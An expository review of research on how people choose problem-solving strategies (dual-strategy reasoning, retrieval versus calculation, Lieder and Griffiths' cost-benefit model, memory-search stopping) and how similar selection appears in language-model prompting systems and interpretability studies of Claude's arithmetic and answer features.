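*Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (2025) contrasted dual-process theory with an approach that studies how people's errors are distributed. On this approach, it is too simple to say that people answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem because they fail to check an intuition.

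### Judging likelihood or looking for a counterexample

People also differ in how they reason once they have begun. In 2005 Verschueren, Schaeken and d'Ydewalle proposed the dual-strategy model, in which people use either a statistical strategy or a counterexample strategy to judge whether a conclusion follows.

In the syllogism about roses, someone using the statistical strategy estimates how likely it is that roses are flowers, given the premises and everything else they know. It is almost certain, so they accept the conclusion. Someone using the counterexample strategy looks for a case that fits the premises but not the conclusion. Cows need water but are not flowers, so needing water does not make something a flower. This person therefore rejects the conclusion, which is the logically correct answer.

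Henry Markovits and colleagues identify a person's strategy by adding numbers to logic problems. For example, a problem might say that every lily in a garden is scented, and ask whether it follows that a certain scented plant there is a lily. In one version 95 of the garden's 100 scented plants are lilies, and in another only 50 are. The conclusion doesn't follow in either version, because at least five of the scented plants aren't lilies. People who accept the conclusion more often in the first version are using the statistical strategy, and those who ignore the numbers are using the counterexample strategy.

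*Mental Models or Probabilistic Reasoning or Both* (Beeson, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for this model. People using the statistical strategy generally answer faster than those using the counterexample strategy. They are also more influenced by whether they believe the conclusion, although belief affects both groups. In a 2013 study by Markovits and colleagues, people favoured the statistical strategy under time pressure and the counterexample strategy when they had plenty of time.

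The time-pressure result could mean that people choose a quicker strategy when they know time is short. But they might also start looking for a counterexample, run out of time and fall back on how likely the conclusion seems. Since researchers infer the strategy from the pattern of answers, they can't tell when a person settled on it or whether that person tried the other strategy first.

Beeson and colleagues stress that the statistical and counterexample strategies each contain both Type 1 and Type 2 thinking, although the statistical strategy looks like Type 1 and the counterexample strategy like Type 2. For example, the cows may come to mind instantly, while estimating a likelihood from several pieces of information can take some thought.

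Beeson and colleagues conclude that the model is well supported and very promising, but that researchers still need to work out the steps of each strategy. They suggest that people using counterexamples build mental models, or small representations of what the premises allow, while people using statistics follow rules of thumb about probability. Changing the order of the premises is one way to test this. "All poets are readers, and all readers are dreamers" puts the two mentions of readers side by side. "All readers are dreamers, and all poets are readers" separates them, which should make it harder to combine the premises into one mental model. The change should therefore hinder people who use counterexamples more than people who use statistics.

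In their review, Beeson and colleagues put individual differences in strategy at the core of the model. They suggest that working memory, habits of thought and ideas about what the task requires influence which strategy a person uses. They do not regard this preference as completely fixed, because some people show no clear preference and may switch strategies between problems. They say that researchers still need to find out how selection works and how far it is deliberate, and they do not claim that people select a strategy in a distinct step before they reason. They cite Reder and Ritter's experiments as evidence that misleading cues can impair selection.

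Morris and Schunn (2002), in *Logical Strategery*, had placed more weight on the problem itself. They described seven strategies for logical reasoning, including recalling an earlier solution. In their account, the choice depends on how well each strategy has worked before and how well its demands match the problem. If Bill is to the right of Fred and Fred is to the right of Sam, for instance, it is easy to picture the three in a row, but a problem about abstract rules may suit a verbal strategy better. This is close to Siegler's view of arithmetic, but it is a framework for future experiments and does not establish that people compare strategies before using one.

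### Retrieval, calculation and the two types

Retrieval often resembles Type 1 thinking and calculation often resembles Type 2. An adult knows immediately that 3 × 10 is 30, while a child may at first have to add 10 + 10 + 10.

Retrieval and calculation don't match fast and slow thinking exactly, though. Retrieval may need some working memory too, since the tones in Imbo and Vandierendonck's experiments slowed it. It can also be slow and effortful, as when someone spends a minute trying to remember a name. Calculation can be fast and automatic, if Uittenhove and colleagues are right about very small sums, and in Rickard's model it consists of retrievals. Even the intuitive answer "10 cents" probably comes from a quick calculation rather than a stored fact.

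Retrieval and calculation also usually lead to the same answer. Someone who remembers that 8 + 6 is 14 will agree with someone who counts correctly, so a conflict between answers cannot normally be the reason a person counts. In De Neys's model, a single weak intuition can trigger deliberation. If "14" comes to mind with a strength of only 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.8, which is above a threshold of 0.7, so the person works out the sum. The confidence criterion in Siegler and Shrager's program works in almost the same way.

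## Selection as a learned estimate of cost and benefit, 1988 to 2024

The confidence criterion in Siegler and Shrager's program and the threshold in De Neys's model both determine when an answer is too doubtful to accept. Neither depends on how long the alternative would take or how much a correct answer is worth. Someone who will win a thousand dollars for solving 23 × 27 has more reason to calculate carefully than someone passing the time on a train, even if both are equally unsure of the answer.

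In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986; journal version 1988), Payne, Bettman and Johnson studied this trade-off between accuracy and effort in choices between gambles. Each gamble's payoff depended on which of several outcomes occurred, and each outcome had the same probability in every gamble. The thorough strategy is to multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results for each gamble and pick the gamble with the highest total. A much quicker strategy is to look only at the most likely outcome and pick the gamble that pays the most if it occurs.

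Payne and colleagues measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two, as Johnson and Payne had in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* (1985). With four gambles and four outcomes, the thorough strategy takes roughly 51 steps: 20 numbers to read, 16 multiplications, 12 additions and 3 comparisons. The quick one takes about 14. If each step takes a second, a person with 15 seconds can finish the quick strategy but would still be reading numbers under the thorough one. In computer simulations, Payne and colleagues found that several shortcuts were more accurate than the thorough strategy under time pressure, but that no single shortcut did well on every kind of problem.

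People adapted in the same direction. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) describes the 1988 experiment, in which participants had to click on a payoff or probability to see it. Someone using the thorough strategy would spend about 25 percent of the time on payoffs for the most likely outcome, while someone using a shortcut might spend up to 100 percent. Participants spent a larger share of their time on those payoffs when that outcome was much more likely than the others, and when they had only 15 seconds. The four types of problem came in random order without feedback, so people were adjusting to each problem as it appeared.

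The effect of the time limit is hard to interpret. If people always start with the most likely outcome, a deadline that cuts them off will increase the share of time they spend on that outcome, even if they haven't changed strategy. The effect of the probabilities is better evidence of selection, but people could have either chosen a shortcut at first glance or skipped each unlikely outcome when they came to it.

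### Learning which strategy pays

In 1978 Beach and Mitchell proposed that people explicitly weigh the costs and benefits of each strategy. Lieder and Griffiths point out that this analysis would usually take longer than using the most accurate strategy. Later researchers therefore looked for simpler ways people could learn from experience which strategy to use.

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people have an expectancy for each strategy, which rises or falls with the payoffs it brings. In their theory, people choose strategies in proportion to these expectancies, as in Siegler and Shipley's program. To test this, they had people make 168 choices between two investments, each rated on five attributes of known reliability. One strategy, take-the-best, uses only the most reliable attribute on which the two investments differ. The other weighs all the attributes. Take-the-best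 suited the problems in one condition, and weighing all the attributes did in the other. The suitable strategy led to positive feedback 92 percent of the time, and the other strategy did 58 percent of the time.

If positive feedback means winning 15 cents and negative feedback means losing 15, the suitable strategy earns an average of 12.6 cents per choice and the other earns 2.4. If both expectancies start at 150 cents, they will be about 402 and 198 cents after 20 uses of each strategy, and the person will choose the suitable strategy 67 percent of the time.

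Rieskamp and Otto's participants gradually came to favour the suitable strategy in both conditions. *The importance of learning when making inferences* explains an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks in the same way, since its participants did not anticipate which strategy would succeed. But a person who learns only which strategy works best on average will use it on every problem, or mix strategies without regard to the problem, so the theory can't explain how Payne and colleagues' participants adjusted their strategies from one gamble to the next.

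### Predicting the value of a strategy

Lieder and Griffiths proposed that people learn to predict how well each strategy will work on the particular problem in front of them. The value of using strategy *s* is

*V*(*s*) = *E*[*U*] − *γE*[*T*]

where *E*[*U*] is the expected worth of the result, *E*[*T*] is the expected time and *γ* is what a unit of time is worth to the person. People can estimate *γ* from how much they have been earning per minute. They then choose the strategy with the highest predicted value. (Researchers have since trained language models on the same cost-benefit rule.)

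The predictions come from features of the problem that are easy to notice, such as the size of the numbers. Predicted time is a weighted sum of these features, and the predicted chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*S*))

where *S* is another weighted sum. After using a strategy, the person compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the weights. For a prediction of time from a single feature *f* with weight *w*, the rule is

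new *w* = *w* + *k*(*t* − *wf*), with *k* = *vf* / (*vf*² + *σ*²)

Here *t* is the time the strategy took, *v* is the variance of the person's estimate of the weight, and *σ*² is the variance in times due to chance. Suppose a child expects each count to take 1 second, with *v* at 0.25 and *σ*² at 1. A sum that needs four counts takes 2.4 seconds instead of the predicted 4. Then *k* is 0.2, and the estimate falls from 1 second per count to 0.68. The child now expects a sum with nine counts to take 6.1 seconds instead of 9, without having tried one. *v* also falls to 0.05, so the next surprise will change the estimate less.

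People who always chose the strategy with the best prediction would not find out when a less familiar one is better. In the model, the person therefore draws each weight at random from the range that still seems plausible, and uses those draws to choose. The weights for an unfamiliar strategy have a wide range, so it sometimes looks best and gets tried. Drawing at random serves the same purpose as the "novelty points" that Siegler had to add to his program.

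Suppose a child can solve 3 + 5 by counting out both numbers and then the total, by counting on from 5, or by retrieving the answer from memory. In Lieder and Griffiths' simulation of children's addition, each count takes half a second and goes wrong 4 percent of the time. The first strategy takes 16 counts (3, then 5, then all 8), and the second takes three. Suppose also that retrieval takes half a second and is right 60 percent of the time, and that any miscount makes the answer wrong. The last two columns give the value of each strategy, in seconds, when a correct answer is worth 100 seconds of the child's time and when it is worth 2.

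| Strategy | Correct (%) | Time (s) | Value if worth 100 s | Value if worth 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting everything | 52 | 8.0 | 44.0 | −7.0 |
| Counting on from 5 | 88 | 1.5 | 87.0 | 0.3 |
| Retrieval | 60 | 0.5 | 59.5 | 0.7 |

A child who cares about the answer should count on from 5, and one who hardly cares should say whatever comes to mind. For the child who cares, retrieval becomes the best choice once it is right more than about 87.5 percent of the time.

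Lieder and Griffiths used the 100-second figure in their simulation. It reproduced the rise and fall of counting and the eventual dominance of retrieval about as well as Shrager and Siegler's SCADS did, so these data don't favour either model. The simulation's three features are the two numbers in the sum and the strength of the answer most strongly linked to that sum in memory. To use the third feature, the model has to access the stored answers before deciding whether to retrieve one. In arithmetic, its prediction is therefore close to the first step of retrieval in the models that always search memory first.

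### Choosing how to sort a list

To compare the theory with its rivals, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways of sorting a list of numbers. In cocktail sort, a person sweeps back and forth through the list and swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. In merge sort, the person combines small sorted groups into larger ones. Cocktail sort is quick for short or nearly sorted lists, but extremely slow for long lists in nearly reverse order, where merge sort is better.

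After 11 practice lists, participants saw 18 new ones and said which method they would use for each. They knew they would later have to sort one of these lists by the method they had chosen for it. They chose merge sort for 82 percent of the long, nearly reversed lists, 30 percent of the long, nearly sorted ones and 27 percent of the short ones. Of the participants, 83 percent chose merge sort more often for lists where it was the better method than for lists where it was the worse one.

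Lieder and Griffiths' model did this in 70.5 percent of simulations. The best rival, a version of SCADS with categories of list tailored to the experiment, did so in 59 percent. No version of Rieskamp and Otto's model or the similar RELACS model reliably predicted the result. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so a program that learned only average results would stick with it. When Lieder and Griffiths removed the features from their model, it no longer matched people's choices either.

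The result shows that people can select a strategy from features of the problem, but it is weaker evidence that they do so by a quick learned prediction. Participants may have reasoned that a reversed list would need very many swaps, which could also explain why they outperformed the model. Lieder and Griffiths also picked this design because their simulations had shown that the rival models would fail on it. Participants had to choose a strategy before they could sort anything, so the experiment separated selection from execution by design, as Reder and Ritter's had.

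The simpler theory fit Rieskamp and Otto's own data better, with an average squared error of 0.0018 compared with 0.0043 for Lieder and Griffiths' model. It still fit better after a correction for the number of adjustable parameters. In that experiment one strategy suited every problem, so using the features of each problem brought little advantage.

Lieder and Griffiths therefore ran a similar experiment in which each strategy was right on half the problems and wrong on the other half. Anyone who used the same strategy throughout would score 50 percent. The 100 participants made the right choice on 76 percent of trials, rising from 70 percent in the first ten to 80 percent in the last ten. However, 73 percent were already right on the first trial, before they could have learned from feedback. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that people may have used some other single strategy that works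 on both kinds of problem.

### Deciding how to decide

Every decision about effort itself takes effort. If people should weigh up strategies before using one, they should presumably also consider whether the weighing is worth the effort, and then whether that consideration is worth it. Lipman (1991) describes how such questions lead towards an infinite regress. This problem differs from De Neys's paradox, which is that people seem to need the deliberate answer before they can know whether to deliberate.

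Lieder and Griffiths reply that people learn the value of a strategy instead of working it out each time. Once people have learned the weights, choosing takes only a few sums and a comparison. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a small neural network could do this in a fraction of a second, with the comparison taking less than a tenth of a second. People have to try poor strategies to find out that they are poor, but they can use what they learn on many later problems.

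This explains how a person could stop the regress. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) addresses the separate question of what makes it rational to stop at one level instead of going on to the next. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, discusses two usual answers: relaxing the standards of rationality for people with limited minds, and judging behaviour by the quality of the deliberation behind it. Lieder and Griffiths leave open whether their mechanism is the best possible for a mind with limited resources.

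Even a learned prediction takes effort, because the person has to notice the features it depends on. In Lieder and Griffiths' simulation of the investment task, the model processes the reliability of every attribute before it chooses take-the-best, a strategy whose main advantage is that it ignores most of the information.

### When choosing is worth the time

A simple calculation shows when a choice is worth its cost. Suppose two strategies are equally accurate, and on every problem one of them is faster by *g* seconds. Someone who always uses the same strategy has the faster one on a share *b* of problems, and wastes (1 − *b*)*g* seconds per problem on average. Someone who chooses each time picks the faster strategy on a share *a* of problems but spends *c* seconds choosing, so they lose (1 − *a*)*g* + *c*. Choosing pays only if the second loss is smaller, which means that

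(*a* − *b*)*g* > *c*

The gap must therefore be larger than the time it takes to choose, but that alone is not sufficient. If each strategy is faster on half the problems and the person never chooses wrongly, *a* − *b* is 0.5, and the gap must be more than twice the time it takes to choose. If one strategy is faster on 90 percent of problems and the person still never chooses wrongly, the gap must be more than ten times that time.

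Sorting methods can differ greatly in how long they take. Lieder and Griffiths timed people who had to use each method and derived equations for how long each takes. By a rough count of the steps, sorting 64 numbers in reverse order would take about 17 minutes by cocktail sort and 7 by merge sort. If the list were nearly sorted, cocktail sort would take about a minute and merge sort would still take 7. With equal numbers of each kind of list, someone who always chose the faster method would save an average of about 3 minutes per list over someone who always used merge sort, so spending a minute on the choice would be worthwhile.

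Choosing well saves much less time on simple sums. Cragg and colleagues' undergraduates were 0.65 seconds faster by retrieval than by decomposition. Even a perfect choice between the two could save at most half of that, about 0.33 seconds per problem. Reder and Ritter's participants took about 0.6 seconds to choose, so choosing at that speed would use more time than it saved.

In Imbo and colleagues' estimation task, students who chose how to round took 4.2 seconds longer per problem than those who always rounded down, and choosing gave a closer estimate on only 12 more problems in every 100. Choosing was therefore worthwhile only if each additional closer estimate was worth about 35 seconds of a student's time.

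The condition is different if the person can try retrieval first and calculate only when it fails. Suppose a share *q* of searches fail and each failed search takes *d* seconds. Searching first wastes *qd* seconds per problem on average, while a perfect chooser spends *c*. Choosing first therefore pays only if

*qd* > *c*

Calculation time doesn't affect the comparison, because both people calculate the same answers. If a failed search lasts 1.4 seconds and choosing takes 0.6, choosing first saves time only when more than 43 percent of searches would fail. Schunn and colleagues' participants chose to calculate about 66 percent of the multiplication problems. Even if all those searches would have failed, choosing first would have saved only about a third of a second per problem. The case for choosing first is stronger when a failed attempt has worse consequences, as it did under Reder and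 Ritter's rules.

People do learn to put in less effort when it isn't worthwhile. In another of Lieder and Griffiths' experiments, participants had four minutes per block to win as many points as possible from gambles. In some problems every payoff was between 990 and 1,010 points, so the best policy was to pick any gamble at once. Over the experiment, the share of problems in which people looked at any payoffs fell from 37 to 19 percent, and they earned more points per second. Loss of interest could also explain this drop, so a further experiment made careful thought more worthwhile as it went on. In that experiment, the share of low-stakes problems in which people looked at payoffs rose from 49 to 59 percent.

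### Search a little longer or stop

People who search memory first still have to decide when to give up. Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues (2023, in print 2024), in *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall*, treat this as a decision people make again at every moment of the search.

In their model, each tenth of a second adds a random amount to the person's progress towards recalling the answer. The average amount is the strength of the memory, and the answer comes to mind when total progress reaches 1. The person doesn't know the strength, but estimates it from progress so far. After *t* steps and total progress *z*, the estimate is

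*m* = (*z*/*σ*² + *m*₀/*σ*₀²) / (*t*/*σ*² + 1/*σ*₀²)

where *σ* is how much progress varies from step to step, *m*₀ is the strength the person expected beforehand and *σ*₀ is how uncertain that expectation was. This estimate serves as the feeling of knowing, and it changes as the search continues.

In the first experiment, a correct answer earned 3 cents, and the fitted cost of searching was about 0.024 cents per step. The other fitted values were 0.139 for *σ*, −0.002 for *m*₀ and 0.186 for *σ*₀. Suppose someone has made 0.5 of the required progress after one second, or ten steps. Their estimated strength is 0.047 per step, so they can expect to finish in about 11 more steps, at a cost of 0.26 cents. If they have made only 0.05 of the required progress, their estimated strength is 0.0046 per step. At that rate they would need another 20 seconds, which would cost 4.9 cents, more than the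 3 cents they would earn.

Even then, the person should not necessarily stop at once, because progress may pick up and they can still stop later if it doesn't. The value of continuing therefore depends on when they would later choose to stop. Callaway and colleagues found the best policy by working backwards from the end of the 15 seconds allowed for each question. Under this policy, people would recall strong memories faster than weak ones, but when recall fails, they would take longer to give up on the strong ones.

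To test this, they showed people 40 pictures, each paired with a word, and tested their memory for every pair twice. In the main task, people could type the word or skip the question, and they earned more if they responded quickly. The 506 participants in the analysis recalled 36 percent of the words and skipped 52 percent of the questions. They recalled words they had got right on both earlier tests about a second faster than words they had missed both times, but they took about 0.4 seconds longer to skip words they had previously recalled. A version of the model that stopped at random times could not produce these slower skips with any settings.

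Earlier studies had found that people search longer when they report a strong feeling of knowing, but those people might have inferred the feeling from how long they had searched. The tests here rule out that explanation because they measured memory before the search began, but they don't show what people were monitoring. The model assumes that people can observe their progress exactly, which Callaway and colleagues call unrealistic. People may instead have relied on how familiar the picture was, or remembered how they had done on the tests.

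A second experiment showed that people exercise this control while they are trying to recall an answer. Participants could answer for either of two pictures, but they saw only one at a time and pressed keys to switch between them. They stayed longer on a picture when they had remembered its word better in the earlier tests, and left it sooner when they had remembered the other picture's word better. They usually looked at both briefly before settling on the more promising one.

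The model assumes two separate mechanisms, one that searches and one that decides whether to continue. The second depends on the progress of the first, so selection continues after execution begins. The deciding mechanism can be very simple. Callaway and colleagues show that the best policy is to give up when progress falls below a boundary that changes over time. A person could learn this boundary by trial and error without calculating any probabilities.

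The same reasoning could apply to arithmetic, where a person who gives up on a search can calculate the answer instead. If it does, people who calculate quickly should give up sooner than people who calculate slowly. Callaway and colleagues' experiments could not test this, because participants who gave up just moved on to the next question.

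## From psychology to a separate selector in language models, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 several groups have written prompts that make a language model plan or pick a method before it solves a problem. Plan-and-Solve (2023) has the model break the problem into parts, make a plan and carry it out. Self-Discover (2024) has it select general reasoning methods, adapt them to the task and follow the adapted methods. Meta-Reasoning Prompting (2024) has it compare several methods with the demands of the problem and use the best match. According to Oh, who reviews these methods, Plan-and-Solve reached 76.7 percent accuracy on arithmetic tasks, and Self-Discover improved results on reasoning tasks by 27 to 32 percent. But Oh argues that none of them has the model check whether the chosen method worked.

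Other systems write an answer immediately, then criticise and revise it. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, object that these systems never assess the problem first. They cite a finding by Luo and colleagues that models lose nearly 20 percent in accuracy when they start with a poor line of reasoning, and that later checking recovers little of the loss. The finding is a good reason to care about the first steps, but it doesn't show that naming a strategy improves them. A model that chooses its own strategy may choose a poor one for the same reasons that it would have started badly.

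Oh and Gobet based their design on two theories of how people monitor their own thinking. In 1979 John Flavell proposed that people draw on what they know about themselves, tasks and strategies, and that a feeling of difficulty helps them select a strategy. In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described two levels of thinking, with a higher level that observes the lower one and decides, for example, how long to search memory. Oh and Gobet translate these concepts into the steps of a program, whereas Callaway and colleagues had derived such decisions from the trade-off between the effort of searching and its benefits. Oh and Gobet say that they neither test the design nor prove that it is rational. They also point out that Flavell did not explain how people learn which strategies work, which is the main subject of Siegler's later models and of Lieder and Griffiths' theory.

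### Four prompts and a stopping rule

Oh then turned Flavell's theory into a working system that gives one language model four prompts in a row. In an invented example, a baker sells 12 rolls at $2 each and 3 cakes at $9 each, and the question is how much money the baker takes in.

The first prompt tells the model to analyse the problem without solving it, name two or three mathematical concepts it requires and rate its difficulty from 0 to 1. The second prompt contains the problem, these concepts, the rating and a list of strategies, and tells the model to pick one of the strategies. For the baker's problem, the model might rate the difficulty 0.3 and pick "multiplication and addition".

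The third prompt tells the model to work through the problem step by step with that strategy. The difficulty rating, *d*, determines how much the model may write and how much its output varies:

maximum length = 400 + 400*d* tokens

temperature = 0.3 + 0.2*d*

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to pick a token other than the most probable one. The baker's problem gets 520 tokens and a temperature of 0.36, while a problem rated 0.9 gets 760 tokens and a temperature of 0.48.

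With the fourth prompt, the model scores its solution from 0 to 1 on whether the steps connect, whether the approach is reasonable, whether the calculations are correct and whether the solution answers the question. It also writes a few sentences of explanation. If the average score is at least 0.85, the system stops. Otherwise it starts again and tells the model that low scores suggest the problem is harder than it first seemed. If no solution reaches 0.85 within three cycles, the system returns the answer with the highest average.

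A solution that scores 1 on three of the questions and only 0.4 on whether the calculations are correct still averages exactly 0.85, so the system accepts it. The scores themselves may also be unreliable. Oh cites work by Stechly and colleagues in which models did worse after criticising their own answers and improved only with an external checker.

Oh argues that the scores distinguish a badly chosen strategy from a good one that the model executed badly. But the system makes little use of this distinction, because after either kind of failure the model rates the difficulty and chooses again. The prompt for choosing does not mention which strategy has just failed, so the model can easily pick it a second time. The model sees its earlier attempt only in the third prompt, after making the new choice. Unlike Siegler and Shipley's 1995 program, the system also keeps no record of how well each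 strategy has worked on other problems.

### Strategies or descriptions of the problem?

The strategies come from Didolkar and colleagues, who had GPT-4 label school mathematics problems with the skills they require. Oh says there are 20 strategies but lists 19, and several are nearly identical, such as "multiplication and addition" and "addition and multiplication", or "percentage calculation" and "percentage calculations".

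Most of these labels describe what a problem requires, whereas retrieval and counting are different ways of reaching the same answer. Nobody can solve the baker's problem by "subtraction and division", for example. To pick "multiplication and addition", the model must already have worked out that the takings are the sum of two products, which leaves only 24 + 27 = 51 to compute. Selecting the label is therefore much like taking the first step of the solution.

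A few labels offer a real choice, since a person can often solve the same problem either with an equation ("algebra") or by working backwards ("arithmetic operations"). But no label stands for answering immediately, so the system always calculates and never makes the choice between retrieval and calculation that Reder, Siegler and Rickard studied.

### The test on 659 problems

Oh compared the system with two others on 659 problems drawn at random from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Self-Verification writes three candidate answers, then hides facts from the problem one at a time and tests whether it can work them out from each answer. In the baker's problem, it would hide the price of a roll and try to recover it from the total of $51. Self-Refine drafts an answer, then criticises and revises it up to three times. All three systems used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from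 Meta.

| System | Correct answers | Accuracy (%) | Average time (s) | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Verification | 442 | 67.1 | 7.52 | 1.2 |
| Self-Refine | 451 | 68.4 | 6.98 | 2.0 |
| Monitor-Generate-Verify | 497 | 75.4 | 9.60 | 1.3 |

Monitor-Generate-Verify solved 46 more problems than Self-Refine, a difference of 7.0 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a standard error of

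√[(0.754 × 0.246 + 0.684 × 0.316) / 659] ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. The 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, so the true advantage could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. Because all the systems faced the same problems, a comparison problem by problem would probably narrow this range, but Oh gives only the totals. The advantage is unlikely to be pure luck. How far it depends on the particular prompts is harder to say, because Oh ran each system once, with one set of prompts, and lists the lack of repeated runs as a limitation.

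The system took 28 percent more time than Self-Verification and 37.5 percent more than Self-Refine. It used about 38 more seconds of computing than Self-Refine for each additional correct answer. Oh did not test whether the faster systems would catch up if given the same amount of time.

Oh suggests that monitoring leads to better first drafts, because Monitor-Generate-Verify needed 1.3 attempts on average, while Self-Refine needed 2.0. But a system also stops early if it scores its own work generously. Comparing how many first drafts were correct would test the claim directly, but Oh does not report this for the other systems. An attempt also means something different in the two systems. Dividing the average time by the number of attempts gives 7.4 seconds per attempt for Monitor-Generate-Verify and 3.5 for Self-Refine.

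None of the three scores is high for this model. The best of the three systems solved about 75 percent of the problems, while Meta reported a GSM8K score of 84.5 percent for the plain model when it released the model in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because Meta's prompt included eight worked examples and Oh's prompts included none. Oh did not run the plain model under the same conditions as the three systems, so it is unclear whether Monitor-Generate-Verify is better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning or only better than two methods that make this model worse.

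The evaluation also included no version of the system without strategy selection. Monitor-Generate-Verify differs from Self-Refine in its difficulty rating, strategy labels, variable length and temperature, four scores, and rule for picking the final answer, and any of these could have produced the gain. Leaving out the second prompt would show what selection adds. Picking a label at random would show whether the choice itself matters, since even an arbitrary label might help by making the model write more carefully. But with 659 problems and a margin of about 5 points, an effect of 2 or 3 points would be hard to detect.

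The choice/no-choice method would provide a fuller test. Requiring the model to use each of the 19 labels on all 659 problems would show which label works best on each problem, and so how often the selector picks well. This would take 12,521 runs, or about a day at 7.4 seconds each. Practice with a required label might influence a student's later choices, but it would not influence the model's, because a model does not learn from one run to the next unless someone trains it or puts the earlier run in its prompt.

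### Checking the human evidence

Oh cites four works on human thinking to justify selecting a strategy before executing it.

| Work | Oh's claim | What the researchers found | Sense of "separate" supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reder (1987) | People have a distinct selection phase before execution | Recent success and advice changed how people answered questions about stories | Compatible with separation in time, but does not establish it |
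| Beeson and colleagues (2019) | Dual-strategy models treat selection as a separate mental act | People differ in their reasoning strategies; how they select one is still unclear | None |
| Rickard (2004) | The shift from calculation to retrieval shows that selection and execution are independent | Response times for individual problems dropped suddenly with practice | None |
| Imbo and colleagues (2007) | Working-memory load affects the two independently | Load slowed execution and also changed people's choices | Separately measurable |

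Oh describes Reder's theory correctly, but the experiments do not rule out that people started a memory search and soon gave up. Beeson and colleagues are a weaker source because they do not claim that selection is a distinct step. Practice moves people from calculation to retrieval, as the citation of Rickard suggests. But in Rickard's model practice also speeds retrieval, so the shift does not make selection independent of execution.

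The citation of Imbo and colleagues is the most misleading. Load affected both selection and execution, which is not evidence that either can change without the other. The citation is accurate if "independently affected" only means that load affected each process when the researchers measured them separately.

Schunn and colleagues' blank trials and Rickard's alphabet arithmetic would have been better evidence for independent effects, though neither shows that people have a separate selector.

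Monitor-Generate-Verify uses one prompt for selection and a later one for execution, and an engineer can score the two separately. But the same network responds to both prompts, so selection and execution do not have separate mechanisms in any obvious sense.

A finding about language models supports separating planning from execution more strongly than any of the four human studies does. As Oh notes, Qin and colleagues found that models with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network) could reliably identify a plan for solving a mathematical problem, but only much larger models could carry it out. If this holds more widely, a small model could plan for a large one with little extra computation, even if human minds don't divide the work this way. But the plans would have to help the larger model, which may be able to plan just as well by itself.

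### Does a model need to choose one strategy?

Bajic and Rickard's tapping experiments suggest that people carry out one strategy at a time mainly because calculation and retrieval compete for memory. A language model has different limits. To produce each token, it passes the text through a series of layers, each with many parts that work at the same time. The earlier text also remains available, up to a maximum length, so a model that has written down a subtotal can refer back to it after looking something up.

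In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. They looked for features, which are patterns of network activity that correspond to something recognisable, and mapped how these influenced one another. One group of features estimated the sum as near 92. At the same time, another group processed the last digits. Numbers ending in 6 and 9 together activated a feature that works like an entry in an addition table and indicated a sum ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

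The last-digit path is much like retrieval, and the other is much like estimation. Retrieval and calculation usually compete in people, but in the model both paths contributed to the same answer, so selecting one was unnecessary.

The researchers also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text that contains no sums. In one reference to a journal article, the model had to predict the year of publication. The volume number was 36 and the journal's first volume had appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected. This is good evidence that the feature helps produce the answer.

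Something in the model must also determine when to add. For the expression (4 + 5) × 3, features that represent 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, lead it to multiply the 9 by 3 and answer 27. These features come closest to a selector for arithmetic, but they work during the calculation rather than before it. The researchers left open how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

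A later paper, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), also finds arithmetic split among parts of a network. It identifies separate circuits for different digit positions, such as units and tens, and confirms their roles by intervening in them. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together perform one computation. As the paper acknowledges, there is still no unified account of how models do basic arithmetic. Deng and colleagues suggest that models mainly recognise patterns of symbols, while Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that they represent numbers along a spiral and add them somewhat as people add hours on a clock face.

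Comparing circuits could directly test whether a model uses separate mechanisms for two tasks. Researchers can find the circuit for each task and measure how much the two overlap, or test whether the circuit for one task can also perform the other. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) examines whether language and arithmetic depend on different parts of a model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle a sum written in symbols, in words or in computer code. Researchers could use the same methods to compare the circuit for choosing a strategy with the circuit for executing it. Psychologists have no equally precise method, because they cannot switch off one small set of a person's neurons and repeat the problem.

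### A feeling of knowing in Claude

The Anthropic researchers found a closer parallel with human strategy selection when they studied what determines whether Claude answers a question. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, and because the name was unfamiliar to the model, it replied that it could not find a record of such a person. The features that lead to such refusals are active by default, but a familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress them. When the researchers artificially activated these familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

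The same process may explain some false answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he had not written. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. People made a similar mistake in Reder's game-show task. In both cases, familiarity with the question led to an answer, or an attempt at one, without the knowledge to support it.

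This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than anything in Monitor-Generate-Verify, since the features that determine whether the model answers differ from those that supply the name of a sport. But the two groups are active at the same time, and the outcome depends on which has more influence. Claude seems to have separate mechanisms that work in parallel, while Oh's system uses one mechanism twice in succession. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get strong effects, so they have probably found only part of the process.

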